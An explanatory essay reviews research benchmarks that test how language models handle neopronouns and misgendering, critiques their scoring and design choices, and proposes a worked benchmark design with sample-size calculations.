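| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 88 | 47% |

No survey covered here measures the first column, so *xe* may be either strong or weak evidence that someone is non-binary.

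The statistical link between pronouns and gender is good enough for comparing *he* with *she* across a large body of text. "Mind the GAP" reports nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one in Wikipedia, and an error of about 1% in the genders inferred from pronouns could not explain that imbalance. The link is also good enough for studying stereotypes. If a system treats a nurse differently when the text says *she*, it is responding to the gender the word conveys, whatever the nurse's own gender.

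Inferring gender from pronouns is not accurate enough for decisions about one person or for studying a small group. In the example, the 341 non-binary people who go by *she* are less than 1% of everyone who does, so counting them as women would hardly affect a study of women. But they are a third of all the non-binary people, so a researcher who identified non-binary people by their pronouns could miss many of them.

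### The identity task in MISGENDERED+

*Do They Understand Them?* tests models on inferring gender from pronouns. Besides the fill-in task, its benchmark, MISGENDERED+, has 19,800 items in which a model reads a short text and chooses a person's gender. In one item, Alex is very emotional, and the text continues, "Xe cried loudly and often." The model must choose the gender identity the person "most likely" has, based on the pronouns, from male, female and non-binary. The researchers mark only non-binary as correct.

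The items pair each type of pronoun with typically male, typically female and neutral names. There are 1,800 items each for *he* and *she*, and 16,200 for neopronouns. The paper does not list *they* as a type, but the neopronoun group may include it, because 16,200 items would cover nine pronouns at 1,800 each and the paper lists only eight neopronouns.

The table shows how often each model gave the expected answer for neopronouns, and for *he* with a typically female name:

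| Model | Neopronoun, male name | Neopronoun, female name | Neopronoun, neutral name | he, female name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.3% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.7% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 52.8% |

The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign that models rely too much on names. That is probably true of the three models that did worse on neopronouns when the name was male. But the names are also uncertain evidence, since the paper labels Alex as male in its sample item and as unisex in its discussion.

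The answers in the last column are harder to count as mistakes. Someone called Abigail who goes by *he* could be a trans man who has kept his name, a woman who uses *he*, or a non-binary person. The expected answer is male. Claude often chose something else, and the paper does not report what. If it usually chose non-binary, that was a reasonable guess. The text does not establish the person's gender, but the models could not say so because the prompt required them to choose one of three letters. The highest score therefore goes to the model that most often infers gender from the pronoun.

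The best defence of the task is that "most likely" makes the answer a guess, and non-binary is a sensible guess for *xe* under two of the three assumptions in the earlier table. But the researchers score non-binary as the only correct answer, as though it were a fact about the person. Unlike a two-gender test, this one has a third category for *xe*, but it puts everyone who uses *xe* in that category, so the pronoun still determines the gender.

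They justify the task by saying that summarizers, virtual assistants and moderation tools must infer people's gender from pronouns. But a summarizer given "Xe cried" can reuse *xe* without inferring gender, and a "non-binary" label would not help it choose between *xe*, *ze* and *they*.

The original MISGENDERED avoided this problem because it tests only whether a model uses a stated pronoun. Hossain and colleagues also warned against inferring gender from pronouns, but their terminology is less careful. They call *they* and the neopronouns "non-binary pronouns", then have to explain that people who use them may not be non-binary.

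In the newer paper, the sample prompts and the table of data sizes match the version of the identity task about gender, but one passage describes the task as choosing the right pronoun set from a list. Choosing a pronoun set would have been a fair test of whether a model can recognise *xyr* as a form of *xe*.

### "Other" as a single class

Researchers who study pronouns other than *he* and *she* often group them into one class, called "other", "neutral" or "non-binary". Dev and colleagues call it counter-productive to treat non-binary genders as a single third category, and people in their survey saw this as harmful. Merging pronouns also makes the results harder to use.

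Suppose a test has 950 items with *they* and 50 with *xe*. A system that gets 90% of the *they* items right and none of the *xe* items scores 85.5% on the merged class. A developer who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect that the system cannot handle *xe*. Real averages also hide large differences. In MISGENDERED+, DeepSeek-V3's average for neopronouns without solved examples combined scores of 70.0% on *thon* and 1.2% on *vi*.

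Models also get these pronouns wrong for different reasons. *They* can be plural, *fae* is also a noun, and *xe* is rare. A developer might address these problems with better examples of singular *they*, sentences that use *fae* as a pronoun, and new tokens for the forms of *xe*. A merged score does not show which fix to try.

Small samples can justify merging. If a collection of real articles has five sentences with *fae* and a system gets three right, the standard error is:

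√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.22

A score of 60% for a single neopronoun is almost meaningless if it comes from only a few sentences. Merging several neopronouns into one score based on 100 sentences reduces the standard error to 5 percentage points. This gives a usable average, although it mostly reflects the most common pronouns. Merging can also protect privacy. Only one of the 19 people in the survey by Dev and colleagues used *xe*, so a separate result for *xe* users would have described one person's answers.

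This excuse rarely applies to templates, because a program can produce as many sentences as the researcher needs. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, treated five neopronouns as one group without giving a reason. They had six templates and 82 words for positive traits, enough for about 490 sentences per pronoun. They list the pronouns as *co*, *vi*, *xe*, *cy* and *ze*, and credit Hossain and colleagues, whose list has *ey* but no *cy*. If *cy* is not just a typo in the paper, one of the five pronouns tested was not from that list, and readers could not tell from the merged results.

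### Does "no bias" mean fair treatment?

Shrestha and colleagues wanted to know whether language models associate good character and particular personality traits with one gender. They tested seven masked language models, an older type that learns by filling in blanks. Their sentences resemble "She is known for her cautious personality". For each one, they compared how probable the model found the gendered word when it could see the trait and when the trait was hidden:

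association = log(probability with trait visible ÷ probability with trait hidden)

A score of 0 means that seeing *cautious* makes the word neither more nor less likely. Dividing by the second probability corrects for how common a word is, so that *he* does not seem more strongly associated with *cautious* than *she* merely because models predict *he* more often.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on the gender group. They treated a share below 1% as no bias, 1% to 9% as small and 9% to 25% as medium. In BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the differences between neopronouns and the male or female words were mostly small or absent. The two versions of ALBERT showed small to medium bias against neopronouns, but no bias between male and female words.

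A result near zero could mean that a model treats people who use *xe* fairly, or that it has barely learned the word. If the model gives *xe* a probability of 0.00002 whether or not the trait is visible, the word's association with every trait is 0, but that doesn't show that the model treats people who use it fairly.

An experiment with BERT by Dev and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible. They measured the average probability of each pronoun in sentences about occupations:

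| Pronoun | Stereotypically male occupations | Stereotypically female occupations | Male ÷ female |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.578 | 0.179 | 3.2 |
| she | 0.156 | 0.417 | 0.4 |
| they | 0.127 | 0.106 | 1.2 |
| xe | 0.000021 | 0.000019 | 1.1 |

BERT looks fairest to *xe* in the last column because it hardly ever predicts the word, and so shows no stereotype about the jobs of people called *xe*. Dev and colleagues also tested BERT on texts that referred to someone with a possessive and then left a gap for the subject pronoun. BERT filled the gap with *he* 86.1% of the time after *his* and with *they* 52.1% of the time after *their*, but never with *xe* after *xir*.

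In other tests too, a model can score about the same for every pronoun because it does badly with all of them. GPT-2 solved about 2% of the maths problems in *GIFI*, whichever pronoun they contained. *GIFI* says that weak models "fail equally across pronouns", and does not take the small differences as a sign of fairness.

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that ALBERT's bias against neopronouns comes partly from a lack of suitable training text. That may be right, but the same lack could explain why the other models showed so little bias. If a lack of training text can produce either result, neither result is good evidence about how a model treats the people who use these pronouns.

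In a further experiment, the same team found medium to large bias against neopronouns in the newer Llama-3.1-8B for all nine groups of traits. But this result depends heavily on the formula. This time they measured how poorly the model predicted each whole sentence and did not correct for how common the word was, and a rare word makes any sentence harder to predict. The gap between male words and neopronouns was also nearly the same for every group of traits, from 1.39 to 1.64. A real prejudice would probably be stronger for some traits than others, so the rarity of the words likely explains most of this gap.

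Another flaw in both experiments is that they mostly compare nouns with pronouns. The male and female groups consist of 94 pairs of words, nearly all nouns such as *father* and *queen*, while the neopronoun group contains only pronouns. Some of the difference may therefore be due to part of speech. Comparing *xe* only with *he* and *she* would have avoided this.

### Two definitions of misgendering

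Misgendering tests avoid some of these problems because they start from a stated pronoun. They still have to define a mistake, and their definitions differ. *MisgenderMender* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024) uses a dictionary definition, in which misgendering is the use of a word, such as a pronoun or title, that does not correctly reflect a person's gender. In 2023, the same researchers had written that gendering someone correctly means using the pronouns that the person prefers.

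Dana, the invented vet, is a woman who uses *they*. Calling Dana *she* matches Dana's gender, so it is not misgendering under the dictionary definition, but it is under the earlier definition because Dana asked for *they*. Pronoun tests usually contain no information about gender, so they can only measure failures to use the pronouns a person asked for.

MisgenderMender is a dataset for detecting and correcting misgendering. It has 3,790 texts about 30 public figures, taken from X, YouTube comments and language models. Each person has a profile with separate entries for name, gender identity, pronouns, gendered terms and any former name. The actor Elliot Page's profile, for example, lists both *he* and *they*, so a text may use either. A test that accepted only one pronoun per person would mark the other wrong.

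However, the researchers chose each person's gendered terms based on that person's pronouns: feminine terms for *she*, masculine for *he* and neutral for *they*. As a result, someone whose profile lists non-binary as their gender and *she* as their pronoun is assigned words like *woman*, which that person may not want. The rule has no entry for *xe*, and nobody in the dataset uses a neopronoun.

The results also show why software cannot detect misgendering by looking for the wrong words. A simple program that flagged every word that did not fit a person's profile found 96.3% of the misgendering in posts from X, but only 22.7% of its warnings were correct, because the flagged word often referred to somebody else. A filter for toxic language found none of the misgendering in texts written by language models, because those texts were polite. GPT-4 did best, with F1 scores of 62.6 on posts from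 X, 85.3 on YouTube comments and 55.9 on model-written texts. The model made mistakes with quotations, questions and statements about what someone used to think.

### When the scoring methods disagree

Even with an agreed definition, the result depends on how researchers score a model. When Subramonian and colleagues scored MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF both from probabilities and from free text, the two methods gave conflicting results about a fifth of the time, and slightly more often with *xe*. To turn a fill-in item into a writing task, they cut the text off before the gap and let the model continue. In another version, they filled the gap with the correct pronoun and let the model continue from the end of the text. For TANGO, they turned the writing task into a fill-in item by blanking out a pronoun in text the model had written and checking which pronoun the model gave the highest probability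 there.

Agreement on about 80% of items sounds respectable, but two unrelated methods could achieve it by chance. If each passed a random 89% of items, they would agree on:

0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.80

This is why the correlations matter more than the raw agreement. They were close to zero on MISGENDERED, no higher than 0.24 on RUFF, and between 0.40 and 0.76 on TANGO. The TANGO correlations were probably higher because its sentences came from the models themselves, while researchers wrote the sentences in the other two. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that models would be unlikely to write sentences like the researchers' ones. The probability scores are therefore more relevant to software that ranks existing sentences, as some speech recognition systems do, than to a chatbot.

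The program checked only the first pronoun in free text, so it missed cases where a model began with the right pronoun and then switched, and it also raised false alarms. When one model wrote about writing things down instead of trying to remember "them", the program treated *them* as the wrong pronoun for a dietitian referred to as *he*.

### What the hand check found

Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations to see what the program was missing, 50 for each combination of six models, four pronouns and two datasets. They marked each as correct, misgendering or containing no pronoun for the person. They agreed on 96% of the 200 texts that both read.

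Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, and the automatic score counts such texts as correct. Llama-3.1-70B used the other three pronouns properly but was especially likely to avoid *xe*, so a high score for *xe* may mean only that the model avoided it. Some people want to be described without pronouns, and a text that avoids them misgenders nobody. But a model that avoids pronouns mainly for people who use *xe* is treating them differently, and a score with only two outcomes cannot show this.

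Models also added gendered words that nothing in the text supported. After reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were *he/him/his*, OLMo-2-7B wrote "Elizabeth is a girl". A girl can use *he*, so the sentence could be true of a real Elizabeth, but the model had no basis for it except the name. Subramonian and colleagues call such cases potential misgendering and say that whether they are actually misgendering depends on the person. Models added gendered words much more often in the texts about named people than in those about people identified by occupation.

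Checking whether a model uses the correct pronouns would miss some problems. One model used *xe* for a person named Bralyn, then described a school that taught students there were only two genders. The researchers suggest that neopronouns in training data may often appear alongside stories of this kind. Models also tended to give everyone in a scene the same pronoun, so that a programmer called *xe* had a boss called *xe*. A pronoun check would find no error here, because the programmer's pronoun is correct and the boss has no stated pronoun, but the pattern fits the evidence from RUFF that models often repeat a recent pronoun without tracking who uses it.

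The hand check included only one neopronoun, *xe*, and gave each person a single pronoun set, so it could not test whether a model can handle someone who uses both *she* and *they*.

### The harms that non-binary people described

Most of these tests count wrong pronouns, but the people surveyed by Dev and colleagues were worried about much else as well. They tried out software for finding names in a text, for coreference and for translation. For each kind, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, and they considered translation the most harmful.

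Dev and colleagues divide the outcomes into two types. Representational harms concern how software portrays people, or whether it recognises them at all. Examples are a program that does not identify an unusual chosen name as a person's name, or a translation that replaces an accepted word for trans people with an insult. Allocational harms deprive someone of a resource or opportunity. The examples here are more specific:

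- A résumé scanner rejects an applicant because it does not recognise the name.
- A program fills in a lease with *he* or *she*, and the tenant has to sign a document with the wrong pronoun.
- A search of legal records misses cases of discrimination because it cannot connect the pronouns to the victims.
- A medical translation uses masculine words for a patient, and nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.
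- An automated grader marks neopronouns as errors in a student's essay.

Most of these are harms that respondents thought could happen, so the list does not show how often they occur. The sample was also narrow, since 17 of the 19 respondents identified as white and all of them knew something about AI. The list is still useful for judging what a benchmark covers. For example, a test of whether a model recognises *xe* as a pronoun is relevant to the grader and the legal search, but not to the résumé scanner.

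Respondents feared that an insurer's software might reject a claim because a diagnosis did not seem to match the patient's gender or pronouns. In this example, the harm comes from inferring gender from pronouns, which the identity task in MISGENDERED+ rewards a model for doing.

Hossain and colleagues asked 33 gender-diverse adults in the United States what software should do about misgendering. More than three-quarters wanted it to detect misgendering, but only half wanted it to correct social media posts automatically. Some worried about free speech, and others worried that corrections would make people who had misgendered them on purpose seem supportive. Participants also worried that someone could use the record of pronouns such software would need to target people, and that the record would treat preferences as permanent when they may change.

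The correct pronoun can also depend on who will read the text. Some participants wanted software to allow for their using neopronouns in LGBTQ spaces and *they* elsewhere. If the software changed *they* to *xe* in an email to such a person's colleagues, it would use a pronoun the person had chosen, but it could reveal something the person had not told those colleagues.

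## How to build a benchmark that covers more pronouns

Anyone who builds a pronoun benchmark has to decide which people it should cover before writing any sentences. Lauscher and colleagues offer a good starting point in five requirements for how language technology should handle pronouns. They wrote the requirements for people who build models, but each can also become a property of a test item:

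| Requirement | Matching test item |
|---|---|
| Do not assume anyone's identity or pronouns | The text mentions John without a pronoun, and writing *he* counts as an assumption |
| Allow existing neopronouns | Sam uses *xe*, and the items cover all five forms |
| Allow new pronouns at any time | Sam uses a set that somebody invented after the model's training |
| Allow several, alternating or changing sets | Sam uses both *she* and *xe*, or switches partway through the text |
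| Let people state their own pronouns | Sam states a set in the prompt, or corrects the model after a mistake |

Lauscher and colleagues based the requirements on their own experience and on conversations with people who use gender-neutral pronouns. They asked 39 people, most of them non-binary, to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.62. Two people completely rejected the requirement not to assume identity, and five were neutral about allowing new pronouns at any time. The survey is good evidence that people affected by these decisions support the requirements, although they might have written a different list.

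The rule against assumptions is difficult to score because a model has to refer to John somehow. Many LGBTQ guides advise people to start with a generic pronoun such as *they* and switch once the other person states a preference. A test item can follow the same order. In the first part, before any pronoun is stated, *they* and the name are both acceptable. The second part states that John uses *xe*, and after that, *they* counts as an error.

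Allowing new pronouns at any time rules out a fixed list of answers. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* builds the same idea into a model of how people learn, using an extended version of a formula called the Chinese restaurant process. In the basic version, a learner who has heard *n* pronouns expects the next one to be entirely new with this probability:

P(new pronoun) = α ÷ (n + α)

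Here α is a positive number that sets how open the learner is to new pronouns. If α is 1, the probability is 1% after 99 pronouns, and it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A benchmark can check for the same openness by including pronouns that no model has seen.

### Where the sentences come from

Benchmark builders can create test sentences by substituting pronouns, ask neopronoun users to write them, or use existing text that people have agreed to share.

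| | Substitution | Sentences by neopronoun users | Existing text, with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Lowest, since most source sentences are about people called *he* or *she* | High, although the writers know it is a test | Highest |
| Cost | Low: programming and checking | Medium: paid writing and checking | High: searching, asking permission and labelling |
| Control over forms and people | High | Medium | Low |
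| Main risk | Wrong replacements and mismatched words | Exposing or exhausting a small group of writers | Identifying people, and including hostile text |

Substitution is the only one of the three that can easily produce thousands of matched sentences, so it suits the main scores. No published benchmark seems to consist of sentences that neopronoun users wrote for it. *ProText* shows that commissioned writing is feasible, since its 100 paid writers produced 640 varied texts. However, the team left out texts about several people because the writers found them confusing, and models mix up pronouns most often in these. A designer who wants texts about several people would have to give writers clearer instructions or ask them to revise a draft.

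GICoref is the closest example of existing text used with permission, because its fan fiction writers agreed to take part. Such a collection is too uneven to compare *xe* with *ze* precisely, but researchers can use it to test whether results from substituted sentences hold for ordinary writing. If the ranking of two models reverses between the two kinds of text, the substituted sentences are a poor guide to which model is better.

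### Substitution, step by step

Suppose a designer wants to turn this sentence pair into one about a person who uses *xe*: "Anna thanked her brother because he had driven her home. She's a waitress, and the car isn't hers."

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Find the referent of each pronoun | *Her*, *she* and *hers* refer to Anna, while *he* refers to the brother and stays |
| Choose the form | *her brother* becomes *xyr brother*, *driven her* becomes *driven xem*, and *hers* becomes *xyrs* |
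| Fix the verb | *She's* becomes *Xe's* (but *They're* in a version with *they*) |
| Check other gendered words | *waitress* may need to become *server*, while *brother* describes someone else and stays |
| Read the result | "Anna thanked xyr brother because he had driven xem home. Xe's a server, and the car isn't xyrs." |

Identifying who a pronoun refers to matters most when a text mentions two people with the same pronoun. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", either woman could be the winner, so the designer should drop the sentence. The designer also needs a program that analyses grammar to choose the right replacement for *her*, and for *his* too, since *his* can come before a noun or stand alone. Contractions need the same analysis because *she's* can mean "she is" or "she has", which become *they're* and *they've*.

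If a source sentence contains another gendered word, such as *waitress*, changing it to *server* assumes that someone who uses *xe* would not want to be called a waitress. Keeping it creates an unusual combination, like the son called *em* in SlayQA, that may lead to model errors. The simplest solution is to choose source sentences that have no gendered nouns for the person the pronoun refers to.

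*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is an open collection of 117 programs that alter text to test or train language software. One of them, "Neopronoun Substitution", can help build a benchmark by replacing *he* and *she* with pronouns from lists compiled by a university and a community wiki. According to its description, a simple look-up table might fail because the right form depends on the context.

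In the published example, "She had her friends tell her about the event" becomes "They had their friends tell them about the event". The program correctly turns the first *her* into *their* and the second into *them*, but despite its name, the example contains no neopronoun. With *xe*, the result would be "Xe had xyr friends tell xem about the event". The sentence is also easy to convert because *had* stays the same with any pronoun and only the pronouns are gendered.

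The description doesn't mention verbs or how to work out who each pronoun refers to. A separate program in the collection, "Gender Neutral Rewrite", changes verbs and nouns, turning *fireman* into *firefighter* and *when he grows up* into *when they grow up*. It works only on sentences with a single gendered person. A designer would need to combine the two programs and add a step that identifies who each pronoun refers to.

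Dhole and colleagues intended the neopronoun program mainly for training data, where a few bad sentences do little harm, but errors matter more in a test. About 1.5% of the Dutch replacements that van Boven and colleagues checked were wrong. That error rate would hardly affect the result of a model that scores 60%, but it could account for most of the errors of a model that scores 98%. A person should therefore read every template after substitution. NL-Augmenter also usefully requires contributors to supply test cases with their code, so that others can see how a program changes difficult sentences.

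### Privacy and consent

Removing names may not be enough to hide a neopronoun user's identity. Most of the neopronoun sets that people typed into the 2025 Gender Census appeared only once, so a rare set can identify someone almost as well as a full name. A designer can replace a rare set with another of the same type, though this makes the data somewhat less realistic. Lauscher and colleagues slightly reworded the Reddit examples they printed to make the original posts harder to find.

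A writer also cannot consent on behalf of other people in the text. The Reddit user who described a difficult conversation with a partner who goes by *ze* could agree to share the post, but the post contains private information about the partner. Stories about invented people avoid this problem. For text about real people, the designer needs permission from the person who uses the pronoun as well as from the writer.

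Before people agree to contribute text, they should know whether others may use it to train models and how long they have to withdraw it. After publication, a designer can delete the official copy but not the copies that others have downloaded. This matters especially for pronouns because people may later change theirs, and the old text would then misgender them.

### Hostile text

The slang dataset *SLAyiNG* shows how much work it takes to find harmless examples in existing text. Veloso and colleagues started with 197,958 sentences from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Most used a slang word in its ordinary sense, such as *mother* for a parent. A language model sorted the sentences first, and the researchers then labelled 5,973 by hand and kept 3,405 as correct and harmless. A search for *star* or *fae* would also return many sentences that don't use the word as a pronoun.

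Readers also disagree about what is harmful. In a trial of 25 sentences, four of the researchers agreed 78% of the time on average, and 88% after they discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. A pronoun project should run a similar trial before the main labelling begins.

It was much harder to tell whether the writer of a sentence belonged to the group it described. Agreement on this between community volunteers and the main researcher was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A project that relies on anonymous posts therefore can't reliably separate neopronoun users from people who mock them. Asking writers for consent helps, because the designer then knows who wrote the text.

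Hostile sentences can still help test software that detects abuse. They should go into a separate file with restricted access, as Veloso and colleagues did with 121 sentences that might be harmful but seemed to come from community members.

### Keeping test items out of training data

If test items end up on the public web, a later model may learn the answers during pre-training. Subramonian and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights because nobody can check whether a closed model was trained on the datasets. They also did not release their data as plain text, partly to keep examples of misgendering from spreading. A compressed or encrypted file is harder for a web crawler to read.

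A benchmark that avoids closed models leaves out the chatbots most people use, because the companies behind them do not release the weights. A better compromise is to publish half of the templates, so that other researchers can inspect them, and keep the other half private. Each test of a closed model still sends the items to the company, so the designer should replace some of the private templates every year.

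Invented pronouns provide further protection because a program can generate a new set for each release. If a model's score rises on *xe* but not on newly invented sets, the model has probably learned about *xe* specifically, from ordinary text or from leaked items. If both scores rise, the model has more likely become better at using whatever pronoun it is given.

### A worked design

The following design tests a chatbot on ten pronoun sets: *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ze/zir*, *fae*, *ey*, *star* and two invented sets. It has 300 sentence templates, 60 for each of the five pronoun forms, and takes first names from a list of 400.

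| Part | Calculation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 sets × 5 forms × 60 templates × 4 names | 12,000 |
| Two people | 10 sets × 5 forms × 60 templates × 4 names | 12,000 |
| Several sets, changes or no pronouns | 4 situations × 5 forms × 60 templates × 4 names | 4,800 |
| Free writing | 10 sets × 300 prompts | 3,000 |
| Total | | 31,800 |

A typical two-person item lists Robin's pronouns as *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself* and Alex's as *she/her/her/hers/herself*. The model then has to complete "Alex waited while Robin parked ___ own car". The word *own* ensures that the car belongs to Robin, so the answer is *xyr*. Half of the items introduce Alex first, so a model can't succeed by copying the first pronoun in the text. Some items show Robin's pronouns in use instead of listing them, and in half of these, the form the model must supply hasn't appeared in the text.

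The two invented sets test different abilities. One is irregular, such as *plo/plom/plen/plens/plomself*, and the prompt has to list all five forms because *plen* can't be guessed from *plo*. The other follows the nounself pattern, such as *drelb/drelb/drelbs/drelbs/drelbself*. The prompt needs to give only the first form and an example of another nounself pronoun, and the model has to work out the rest. A program should check each new set against lists of existing pronouns and offensive words in major languages. These two examples are now in print, so a real test would need new ones.

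The third part of the design covers four situations that most benchmarks leave out:

- Robin is happy with either *she* or *xe*.
- Robin used *she* until last year and now uses *xe*.
- Robin uses *xe* with friends and *they* at work.
- Robin wants people to use no pronouns.

If someone accepts either *she* or *xe*, both answers are correct. A model that always chooses *she* makes no mistakes but never uses *xe*, so the results should include how often it chose each set of pronouns. In the work example, the prompt must specify who will read the text.

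### Separate scores for separate mistakes

If Robin uses *xe*, a model could complete "Robin lost ___ keys" in several ways:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| xyr | Correct |
| xem | Wrong form |
| their | Wrong set |
| Robin's | Avoidance |

In their hand check, Subramonian and colleagues counted the wrong form of the right pronoun set as correct, which made sense because they wanted to measure misgendering. Developers need to count these errors separately, since a model that writes *xem keys* has chosen the right set but has not learned its grammar. Pronoun avoidance also needs its own score. Suppose two models each choose the wrong set 6% of the time, but one avoids pronouns in 2% of answers and the other in 42%. Both would score 94% on a test that counts only misgendering.

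The benchmark should report how often a model avoids each pronoun set, so that readers can see a difference such as 10% for *he* and 42% for *xe*. When a person wants no pronouns, the model should avoid them.

Some pronoun sets share forms (*em* belongs to both the *e* and *ey* sets), so the scoring program has to start from the stated set. KorAP's *Add neo pronoun support*, an update to software for labelling German text, notes that the German neopronouns *et* and *sier* also share several forms, and the software labels all the shared forms as *sier*. This is convenient for searching a corpus, but a benchmark that did the same would mark some correct answers for *et* as wrong.

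Tests that have a model write freely need repeated runs, because the model may use the right pronoun once and fail the next time. Subramonian and colleagues generated five continuations for each item, and the results for MISGENDERED varied most across continuations when the pronoun was *xe*. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* also found more variation between runs for neopronouns than for *he* and *she*. Five continuations per prompt would give 15,000 texts in this design. The designer should average the five results for each prompt instead of treating them as independent tests. People should also read a sample to check the automatic scores, and they can note gendered words that the prompt doesn't support, such as *girl* for Robin.

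The data file needs columns for the pronoun set, form, template and name, but none for gender. It can also record how common each name is among women and men, so that researchers can check whether a model relies on names. These frequencies don't show the gender of any particular person with a given name, such as Robin.

### How many items are enough

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% with *he* and 85% with *xe*. A common standard is to have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For two separate groups of independent items, the number needed per pronoun set is about:

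(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 682

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Stricter versions of the formula give slightly higher numbers, so 690 items per set is a safe target. The required number of items depends heavily on the size of the difference. Detecting a gap between 90% and 88% takes about 3,800 items per set, but detecting one between 90% and 70% takes only about 60, so a small team can still find serious failures.

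Items from one template count for less than independent items. If a model misunderstands "Robin parked ___ own car", it will probably make the same mistake when the name is Sam or Dana. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if items from the same template are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result:

effective number of items = total items ÷ (1 + (items per template − 1) × ρ)

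MISGENDERED has 350,000 items for each pronoun set, but they come from only 50 templates, each used 7,000 times. If the correlation between items from the same template (ρ) is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 250 independent items. Adding more names would not help, because the effective number of items cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250. The identity task in *Do They Understand Them?* has the same weakness. Its 19,800 items come in groups of 600, each built from 20 names and 30 templates. With the same ρ, a group of 600 is equivalent to 125 independent items.

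In the worked design, each pronoun set has 1,200 one-person items from 300 templates:

1,200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 750

This meets the target of 690, as do the two-person items. The designer won't know the true value of ρ until they run a trial. If it is 0.5, the effective number would fall to 480, and the designer would need to write more templates. Results for a single form are less precise because 60 templates and 240 items give an effective number of 150. At that size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

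Comparing pronouns on identical sentences can reduce the number of items needed, because a difficult template is difficult for both pronouns. If changing *he* to *xe* turns 10% of items from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, a paired test needs about 470 independent items to detect the 5-point gap. The designer should still plan for 690, since nobody knows these percentages in advance.

### Objections to wider coverage

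A benchmark should include neopronouns in its results even though few people use them. According to the LGBTQIA+ Wiki, the Trevor Project's 2020 survey had about 40,000 participants, so the 4% who used neopronouns were roughly 1,600 people in that survey alone. A developer with limited time might still help more people by improving *they*, and separate scores let each developer decide what to fix first. If the benchmark also reports an overall average, it can reasonably weight each group by its size.

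A benchmark cannot list every neopronoun, but it does not need to if it tests whether a model can use any set that a person states. About 9% of participants in the 2025 Gender Census typed in at least one neopronoun set that the form did not offer. KorAP's list of German neopronouns, which includes *zet* and a bare asterisk, will need further updates as people invent more. A model that does well on *xe*, *star* and two sets it has never seen will probably handle many others, though very different types, such as emoji, would still need their own test items.

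In a doctoral thesis, Callaway (2022) found that neopronouns were harder to process and produce than *he*, *she* and *they*. People who were more familiar with gender-diverse people and their pronouns generally produced more correct gender-neutral pronouns. To check whether invented pronouns make a fair test, a benchmark should therefore have a group of people complete the same items, including both neopronoun users and non-users. A model's failures are informative if people who can see all five forms of an invented set rarely make mistakes. If these people still make many mistakes, the items are too difficult.

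The benchmark should also report results for invented pronouns under a separate heading, because nobody uses these pronouns and so errors with them don't misgender anyone. Designers include them to predict how a model will treat someone whose pronoun is new to it. Spelling can distort that prediction, since a model may split one invented word into two tokens and another into five. The designer should record each word's token count and choose words that common tokenizers split into about as many tokens as *xem*.

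The objection about other languages is the strongest, because substitution depends on English having little agreement. Mewes and colleagues could translate only 111 of their 240 German task sentences from English and wrote the other 129 from scratch. German possessives were particularly difficult because their endings also depend on the noun for the thing owned. The researchers used only feminine nouns for the owned things, so that every possessive ended in *-e*. This kept the scoring simple, but a model could pass without knowing the other endings.

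German speakers also have not settled which neopronoun goes with which gender-neutral noun. A German benchmark could avoid this by letting the person state the article, noun and pronoun together, such as *dier Tierarzt\*in* and *xier*. Adjectives can carry gender too, but KorAP does not yet label gendered adjectives such as *begeisterte\*n* ("enthusiastic"), which make up about 5% of gendered elements in noun phrases. The five requirements, the separate scores and the sample size calculation work in any language, but native speakers have to write the sentences.

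### What taking part has involved

In most projects, people from the affected communities have commented on a design or checked its data, while researchers made the main decisions. Lauscher and colleagues collected opinions from 149 people in a trial survey before the main one, but participants in both surveys responded to requirements that the researchers had already written. In the *ProText* study, eight neopronoun users judged whether substitution would work, and the team then decided not to include neopronouns.

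Veloso and colleagues had 33 volunteers label 20 sentences each, using the same instructions as the researchers. The researchers chose many of the most sensitive sentences for the volunteers, because a second opinion mattered most for these. As a result, about 20% of the volunteers' sample came from the restricted file, which holds about 3% of the dataset. The volunteers also gave their age, gender and sexuality, and said whether they were trans.

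Contributors to this kind of work give up time and privacy, and some find it distressing. Neither the participants in the main survey by Lauscher and colleagues nor the volunteers for *SLAyiNG* received payment. NL-Augmenter offered its contributors co-authorship, which is valuable to researchers but of little use to most other people. Public credit can also harm contributors by revealing that they use a neopronoun, so they should be able to choose a pseudonym or remain anonymous.

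Subramonian and colleagues recommend putting the people most affected by misgendering at the centre of the process, from defining misgendering to choosing data and scores. For the worked design, a team could hire 12 neopronoun users for ten hours each at $30 an hour, which would cost $3,600. These contributors could choose the pronoun sets, decide which answers count as mistakes, and each write 25 of the 300 templates. Nobody should have to read hostile text to take part, and contributors should see the results before publication, while the team can still correct a description or remove a sentence.
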